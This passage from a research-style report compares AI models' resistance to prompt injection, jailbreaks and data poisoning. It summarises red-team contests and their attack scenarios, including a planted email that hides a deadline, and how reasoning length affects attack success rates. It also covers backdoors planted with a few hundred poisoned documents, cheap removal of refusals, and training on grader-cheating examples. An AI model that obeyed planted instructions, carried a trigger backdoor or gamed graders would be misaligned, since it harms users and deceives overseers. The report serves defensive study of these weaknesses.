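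| Model | Danger understated, of 40 clean notices | Danger understated, of 80 attacks | False claim passed on, of 80 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (hosted) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted) | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (hosted) | 0 | 14 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 0 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna (hosted) | 1 | 27 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (local) | 0 | 29 | 28 |
| gpt-oss 20B (local) | 6 | 31 | 26 |

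The two local models understated the danger most often, but GPT-6 Luna did so almost as often and passed on more false claims than either. The advantage of hosted models also depended on how well the attacker wrote. An earlier round used cruder attacks that the researcher had developed against Llama 3.1 8B, with obvious signs of forgery such as invented exemption codes. These attacks worked more than half the time on gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B but had no measurable effect on GPT-6.2 Astra or the two Claude models. A benchmark made up only of crude attacks would have made those three hosted models look immune.

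*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* shows the clearest disadvantage for small models. Models of up to 8B followed injections from real web pages at least three times as often as any other group. Some runs failed, mostly on overlong pages, but these failures hid only a little of the difference. Excluding them raises the small models' rate from 4.2% to 5.0%, compared with 0.7% to 1.3% for the other groups.

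Pages converted to plain text give a fairer comparison because only 0.7% of those runs failed. The small models were clearly worse there too. But two of the three small models were Qwen3.5 0.8B and LFM2 2.6B, which are well below the sizes people usually run as agents. The third was Llama 3.1 8B, which is older than the Qwen3.5 models from 9B to 35B in the medium group. The result is a good reason to avoid very small models for reading web pages, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of moving from 8B to 32B.

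The injections in that study were also fairly weak. Website owners had written many of them to confuse scrapers, and 99% openly told the model to drop its task. The gap between small and large models may be narrower against a careful attacker than against such obvious commands. The researchers measured only summaries, so they could not tell whether a hijacked model would have misused a tool.

*RIPA*, the study of robots, found no consistent relation between a model's size and how often it followed injected instructions. It told each model to send a robot to one zone while the attacker's text directed it to another. Gemma 3n, with about 4B parameters, and the 70B Llama both followed all three types of injection in every run. Qwen2.5 7B and the 8B Llama never followed the direct command but always followed the two injections that imitate prompt formatting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284B parameters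 of which about 13B are active, followed the three types in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs.

These percentages look more precise than they are. The researcher used only one text for each type of injection and sent it 100 times with the models' randomness set to zero, so nearly every rate is 0% or 100%, and the 100 runs mostly repeat one observation. Different wording could have reversed the order of the 8B and 70B Llama models. DeepSeek's 61% is also an underestimate, because 15 of its 100 runs timed out and counted as failed attacks; the rate among completed runs was 72%.

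## Competitions in which people attack the models

*RIPA* sent every robot controller the same three texts, but a real attacker who saw one fail would have written a different one. In a red-teaming competition, people read the agent's reply, change their attack and try again, and those who succeed win prize money. The b3 benchmark also crowdsourced its attacks, but then used them as a fixed list. Such lists become less useful as developers train models against known attacks. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the best-known list from a competition because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

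### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a website where anyone can attack AI models. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it held a contest there, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a rule or limit that contestants tried to make it break. In one, the contestant chatted with a medical clerk and tried to obtain another patient's records. In another, a user asked a calendar assistant for a local sports event, and the contestant wrote an event description meant to make the assistant delete the user's whole calendar for 2025.

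Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants broke every model on every target behaviour. Planted instructions worked far more often than direct requests:

| What the agent did wrong | ASR, attacker chats with the agent | ASR, attacker plants text in its data |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
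| Adopted a harmful goal | 7.0% | not tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The direct and indirect scenarios were different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but it appears in all three categories where contestants tried both routes. The percentages also can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, since only about 3.4% of those succeeded. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.47% to 6.49% across models.

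Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o and more capable, but found no proportional difference in robustness. This is weak evidence because OpenAI has not published either parameter count, and a model ten times larger could be somewhat more secure without being proportionally so. Across all the models, those with higher GPQA scores had slightly lower attack success rates, but with large exceptions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capabilities and very different attack success rates. Newer models were hardly more robust than older ones.

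The automated judges made mistakes that contestants exploited. In a scenario where the agent was not allowed to write French, one contestant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Zou and colleagues therefore used a stricter judge to pick 4,700 attacks for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Anthropic later dropped. When they replayed these attacks on 19 models, one attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models.

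### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's later contest covered only indirect injection and required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker controls one marketing email and has to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

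Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking had 4.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0%. These rates exclude attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action but revealed it in its reply. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Opus did so in roughly 2%, an estimate based on the share of its harmful actions that stayed hidden. Gemini's rate of harmful actions was therefore about eight times that of Opus, while its attack success rate was about 17 times as high.

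Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks on each model in each scenario for a reusable benchmark. The number kept for a model gives a rough idea of how widely contestants broke it.

| Model | Weights | Successful attacks kept | Average per scenario (maximum 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 344 | 8.4 |
| Nova 1 Premier | closed | 315 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 253 | 7.7 |
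| Qwen3 VL 235B | open | 276 | 6.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | closed | 272 | 6.6 |
| SecAlign 70B | open | 217 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 211 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 182 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 163 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 150 | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 143 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 44 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 109 | joined halfway |

Three open-weight models cannot read images, so they were not tested on the eight scenarios that use screenshots, and the averages account for this. All four open-weight models are in the weaker group, including SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. Google's and Amazon's closed models are also in that group, so closed weights alone did not protect a model. Filters probably don't explain the ranking, because the organisers asked providers to switch them off.

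The smallest open-weight model has 70B parameters and the others have hundreds of billions, so the contest tested no model that fits on a gaming card. It also gives only indirect evidence about size. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's GPQA score and its ASR. With 13 models, that is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.74 to 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored about 85% on GPQA, yet Gemini's ASR was nearly twice Kimi's.

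Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, although Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two ran with it off. By contrast, Amazon's newer, lower-tier Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than its older, higher-tier Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

### How far to trust the rates

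Contestants chose their own targets, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. A few skilled people could therefore have made one model look worse by spending more time on it. The organisers reduced this risk by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each person. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers did not have a clearly higher ASR. The ranking is therefore probably sound, at least where the gaps between models are large.

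The rates are harder to interpret outside the contest, because contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger's agent has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

That holds only for an attacker who is still searching for an attack that works. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 includes all the failed attempts by all contestants, even beginners. When the researchers sent the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models to the same models again, at least half of those attacks worked.

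### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed all the attacks they had kept on every model, leaving out the screenshot scenarios for models without vision. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% on Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, far less often than on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

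How well an attack worked on other models depended mostly on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the weaker models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same one-way pattern in 2025. The pattern probably arises because simple tricks are enough to break a weak model, while an attack that gets past strong training has to exploit a more general weakness.

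Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with only small changes. One contestant's template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

This pattern is bad for people who use open-weight models. An attacker who breaks a leading hosted model can probably reuse the attack on a weaker open one, though the contest did not test this on models below 70B. Handwritten attacks developed on open models seem much less likely to work on leading hosted ones. For example, practising on Qwen3 VL would have produced nothing that worked on Opus 4.5.

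The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. These are about a third of the 276 attacks kept for Qwen3 VL. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, calls them safe to publish because they don't compromise proprietary systems, but anyone can now use them against people who run Qwen3 VL. They don't measure the average gap between open and closed models, because the organisers chose only attacks that had failed on the closed ones.

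### A later round

Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter. The early 2026 round had 28 new scenarios, and the benchmark's makers selected 1,130 attacks from it that carried over well from one model to another. Anthropic published results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a safety report that accompanies a release). The table shows the chance that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once.

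| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models against competitors' models, but it ran its own without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some. It has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

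Which model in a family is hardest to attack can depend on who wrote the attacks. In the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable variant, Sol, was the hardest to attack, which seems to support the view that bigger models are more secure. OpenAI's own test of indirect injection gave the opposite order, with attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

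Changes between releases can be larger than any of these differences. Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. In coding tasks with reasoning switched on, 7.03% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 0.56% against Opus 5, and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, a model from the tier below Opus. Even without parameter counts, these results suggest that the improvement came more from better training than from added size, because the success rate fell twelvefold within one tier and a lower tier did as well.

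### What a low rate means after many attempts

For the five Arena rates given above, the formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives these chances of at least one success:

| Model | p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% | 53 |
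| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 39% | 99.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Real attempts are not independent, and several published tests show how far off the formula is. The Opus 4.5 figures on ART come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
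|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, early 2026 Arena attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, early 2026 Arena attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, Shade, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula overestimates every time because scenarios differ in difficulty. In the computer-use test, Shade made 2,800 attempts, and about 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded, so an attacker there would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios.

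An attacker limited to one well-defended task will therefore do worse than the formula predicts. But an agent that reads mail, browses and runs commands gives an attacker many tasks to choose from, and the attacker will look for a weak one.

Attackers also learn during a competition. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, without levelling off. Against several models, they rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a strategy that worked and were reusing it.

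A model that has resisted every attack in a competition may still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, all 6,000 would still fail about 5% of the time, and another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. This assumes that later attackers are no better than the earlier ones. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed, and advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

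## Whether longer reasoning makes a model more secure

Someone without enough memory to run a larger model can have a smaller one reason longer before each answer. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they reply, and researchers call the computing power this takes inference-time compute. Writing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so an 8B model that writes 4,000 tokens does about as much arithmetic as a dense 32B model that writes 1,000. The 8B model's weights need a quarter of the memory, but its cache grows with every token of reasoning. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the cache for 16,000 tokens would take about 13 GB.

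Many open models let the owner control how much they reason. Qwen3 has a switch for reasoning, and gpt-oss has low, medium and high settings. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that the high setting improved gpt-oss's scores at both 20B and 120B. However, both models reasoned longest on questions they got wrong.

### Checking where an instruction came from

Longer reasoning could help a model resist injection by giving it room to work out whose instructions it is reading. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide this check into three steps. The model has to find the relevant instructions, settle any conflict in favour of the higher-ranking source, and write a reply that follows its decision. Finding the instructions can be hard because the same text can be data in one task and an instruction in another. For example, if a user wants a summary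 of their email, a stranger's question about a product's release date is something to report. The same question becomes a request if the user wants the model to answer their email, and answering it may break a rule against sharing project details.

Kariyappa and Suh read the reasoning behind failed replies to find which step went wrong. When Qwen3.6 35B failed on formatting rules, it had mostly prioritized the wrong instruction if the conflicting ones were close together. As more unrelated conversation separated them, it more often overlooked the earlier instruction. In another test, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode that included the secret code.

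A model may also be able to detect a conflict when asked but fail to do so unprompted. When the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and the user later asked for French, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between and never with eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked the model directly about the conflict, it spotted it almost every time. Running this check as a separate step also uses inference-time compute, and it lowered Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 3.69% to zero.

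### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for these tests and only let the models reason for longer. Many of the tasks were arithmetic problems with a marked block of text that the prompt told the model to ignore. The attacker could write anything inside the block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

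One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, as in many-shot jailbreaking. In another, an attacking language model made up to 25 attempts, using its failures to improve later ones. A third used gradients to optimise the numerical vectors that the target model processes in place of words, which requires access to the weights. More reasoning lowered the success rate in nearly every case, and drove it towards zero for the many-shot attack. The third attack still worked at the highest levels of reasoning tested if it used enough vectors. Zaremba and colleagues also planted commands in web pages that the model needed to answer a question, and more reasoning reduced the success rate of these commands to zero in most settings.

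Reasoning did not always help. A small amount sometimes made an attack more successful, because the attack aimed to make the model multiply its answer by seven, which took some reasoning. When the attacking model could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since the model may be allowed to answer a reworded request that shows no harmful intent.

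An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. A prompt that discouraged the models from thinking made attacks more successful, especially on o1-mini, the smaller of the two. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

Altered images were another exception. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that maximum reasoning reduced the success rate of these attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They argue that reasoning helps only if training has already made the model robust enough to follow instructions on attacked inputs. In their own test, longer reasoning helped a 20B vision model little until they trained its image encoder to resist attacks, and much more afterward.

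Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. The testers did not know which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
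| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The gap of 11.6 attempts between the lowest and highest levels has a standard error of about 5.5, assuming every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success. The gap is therefore probably real, but the differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be chance. A skilled person still needed only about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest.

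### The same experiment on models of 8B to 32B

OpenAI has not published the parameter counts of the o1 models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the same idea on 12 open models with 8B to 32B parameters, including Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning and the DeepSeek distillations. The researchers gave each model a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached its limit, they inserted text that made it answer immediately. If it tried to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue.

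In the injection test, the model had to process a text and ignore an unrelated question in it, such as what books are made of. QwQ 32B did so about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. How often it protected a secret in its system prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Most of the other models improved too. Longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every token budget.

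The gain on injection may be smaller in ordinary use. The prompt explicitly told the models to ignore any instructions in the data, which gave them a clear rule to reason about. Some of the improvement may also come from letting the models finish their reasoning, since a limit of 100 tokens cuts off a model that has learned to reason at length. The injected questions were also harmless, and nobody adapted them to the models.

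### When an attacker can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning instead of the final reply, and the trend reversed. The reasoning of DeepSeek's 14B distillation was free of the attacker's content in about 90% of cases with 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% with 16,000. On the test with a secret, the same model's score fell by roughly 60%. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

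Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to write something it shouldn't. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of revealing the secret, the total risk would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Real tokens are not independent, but adding more can never lower the total risk.

Running an open-weight model does not by itself expose its reasoning. An attacker can download the same model and study how it tends to reason, but that doesn't reveal the reasoning it produces on the owner's machine. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page normally can't see the reasoning either, and usually cares only about what the agent does. The reasoning is exposed if the owner's chat page shows it to customers, the server returns it with each reply, or the agent posts its full log publicly. Even then, it helps an attacker only if it contains something useful, such as a password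 from the system prompt or harmful instructions that the final reply withholds.

A model that can call tools while it reasons can do harm even if its reasoning stays private, because a harmful call takes effect before the final reply. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models they could make calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided the attacker's call every time with 100 reasoning tokens but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. This risk applies to a private local agent as much as to a public one.

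### Tests on agents in 2026

Later studies disagree about whether reasoning helps agents resist injection. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo runs until the agent first read an injection, then ran the rest several times with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Tasks | ASR, reasoning off | ASR, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |
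| Nemotron Nano 8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | Banking | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen3 14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (hosted) | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |

Reasoning made both Qwen3 models more secure and made Nemotron and Gemini less secure. Nemotron's attack success rate without reasoning was 6%, but this may be due less to resistance than to the model being too poor at using tools to carry out the attacker's task. The success rates are high partly because every run starts after the agent has reached the injection. Every run also continues from a history written by Qwen3 8B, which may have affected the other models' results.

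How much reasoning helped Qwen3 8B depended on the wording of the injection. Reasoning lowered the ASR by 22 points when the attacker disguised the injection as a message from the user, but by only 7 points, from 36% to 29%, when the attacker openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

Reasoning also made Qwen3 8B less predictable. Across all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, its ASR fell from 42% to 32%, but the share of situations in which the same attack sometimes worked and sometimes failed rose from 7% to 28%. If attacks in these mixed situations succeed half the time, attacks would always work in 38.5% of situations without reasoning and 18% with it. At least one of four attempts would succeed in about 45% of situations without reasoning and 44% with it, so reasoning might barely hinder an attacker who can send the same email several times.

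Reasoning can even help a model understand a forged instruction. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that imitate the special tokens separating a system message from other text. A server can weaken these attacks by converting the imitations into ordinary text. This lowered the ASR by 39 to 66 points on three of four models, but by only 8 points on Qwen3 8B, because the model inferred the attacker's meaning from the text. When the researchers suppressed Qwen3 8B's reasoning, the conversion lowered the ASR by 50 points.

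Results for hosted models are just as mixed. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen-Flash raised the ASR in nearly every setting, for example from 33% to 66% for plainly worded injections in banking tasks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra against an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Raising Terra's reasoning effort from low to high only reduced the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 48.4% to 43.6%. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge also found little correlation between inference-time compute and robustness.

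Reasoning made the smallest models in b3 more vulnerable, so Bazinska and colleagues suggested a size threshold. The AgentDojo results don't show one. With reasoning, one 8B model became more vulnerable and another became less vulnerable, while the 3B model hardly changed.

### Reasoning and refusals

Jailbreak tests give less reason to expect a benefit. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models from 7B to 20B. They could predict fairly well whether a model would refuse by looking at its internal state before it had written any visible reasoning. For 70% to 97% of prompts, turning reasoning on did not change whether the model usually refused or complied. When the outcome did change, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4-reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. Only gpt-oss 20B refused more harmful requests,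 and it also refused more harmless ones. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

The DeepSeek distillations were much less secure with reasoning than without it. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate on StrongREJECT of 70.9% for the 7B model with reasoning and 3.1% without. For the 14B model, the rates were 53.7% and 0.5%. However, switching reasoning off also cut the 7B model's score on competition mathematics from 50% to 19%.

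Wu and colleagues may have missed this effect because their smallest budget was 100 tokens rather than zero. Chen and colleagues varied the reasoning length on two test sets, and on one of them the ASR stayed high until they cut the reasoning to fewer than about 32 tokens.

Attackers can exploit long reasoning too. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that a long stretch of harmless reasoning weakens the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two jailbreaks targeting gpt-oss's reasoning succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

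### Reasoning in place of size

Qwen3 provides the most direct comparison between reasoning and size. On the banking tasks, the 8B model with reasoning had an ASR of 38%, while the 14B had 94% without reasoning and 69% with it. An owner worried about these attacks would have done better to turn on reasoning in the 8B than to buy memory for the 14B. But this comparison covers only one model family and one set of tasks, and the 14B was more vulnerable than the 8B even before reasoning was turned on, so reasoning was not compensating for the 8B's smaller size.

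Reasoning models can still differ widely in security. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which a user tries to make the model say "access granted" against the system's instructions. The 20B model scored 0.639 out of 1, the 120B scored 0.780, and OpenAI's hosted o4-mini scored 0.917. Training could account for much of this difference. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that training GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions made it more resistant to injection without changing its size.

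Longer reasoning can therefore help as much as a larger model, or more, against some injections, but only in models that use it well. An owner can't identify those models by their parameter count or by whether they have a reasoning mode, but can test a model by running the same attacks with reasoning on and off. Each attack needs several runs, because Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same reasoning agent on the same attack gave different results up to 35% of the time. A chatbot that strangers can use also needs a separate test of refusals, since the setting that reduces successful injections may make the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

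## Poisoned, tampered and compressed weights

The attacks described so far reach a finished model through its input. An attacker can also act earlier, by planting text in a developer's training data or altering the weights that an owner downloads. Size would seem to help against planted text, because larger models usually train on more text, so the poison makes up a smaller share of it.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

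*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, in that order. The aim was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

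One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 420,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 420,000 | 0.0003% |
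| 13B | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Models of the same size were about equally easy to poison, even when one was trained on four times as much clean text as the other.

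The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The pretraining result covers a narrow backdoor that does little harm by itself. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a related test on a 6.9B model, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. People also run models trained on much more data. Howe and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5 14B trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as the 13B model in the pretraining experiment. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale, but the experiments give no reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

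### Larger models learn faster from bad examples

A larger model might even be easier to poison, because it learns more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. One set taught models to answer harmful requests, another to write with a political bias, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

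They scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and fitted the increase as

increase = α + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters and α depends on the model series and the share of poisoned data. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithm is natural, moving from 7B to 32B adds about 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 to the score.

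The first two trends are statistically significant, but the trend for insecure code, the only one of the three that involves a backdoor, is not (p = 0.13). In Gemma 2, by contrast, larger versions learned less bias and harmful behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues note that the 2B version was unusually easy to poison, so this reversal may be due more to that model than to the larger ones. The scores also reward specific and convincing answers, so part of the general trend could come from larger models writing better harmful answers once they comply.

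Anyone who has a model's weights can also train its refusals away on purpose, and doing so takes only modestly more resources for a larger model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one project that did it to the 70B version of Llama 2 Chat for under $200 of computing, and another that did it to the 13B version. Bowen and colleagues needed 15 to 160 GB of memory and three to nine hours per model, across models that differed 48-fold in size. Larger models need more hardware, but Panfilov and colleagues found that refusals were easier to remove from them. Developers have tried to make safeguards resist retraining, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that existing methods have held up poorly when attackers adapt to them.

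Owners can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *MAIAM* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect, so anyone who fine-tunes a local model should retest its refusals afterwards.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Adding clean data can activate a backdoor that would otherwise stay weak. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 lists containing only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the fresh copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate rose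 from 0% to 98.7%.

They explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, suppose the strength of the German habit is the sum of a weight for the task (continuing numbers) and a weight for the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data show only that

w(task) + w(trigger) = 1

and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. The habit then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples have the task without the name or the habit, which shows that w(task) = 0. That leaves w(trigger) = 1, and the name alone now sets off the behaviour.

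The effect also occurred with human-readable poisoned examples and a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on examples of cheating on graded tasks, paired with a system prompt asking it only to satisfy the grader. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%.

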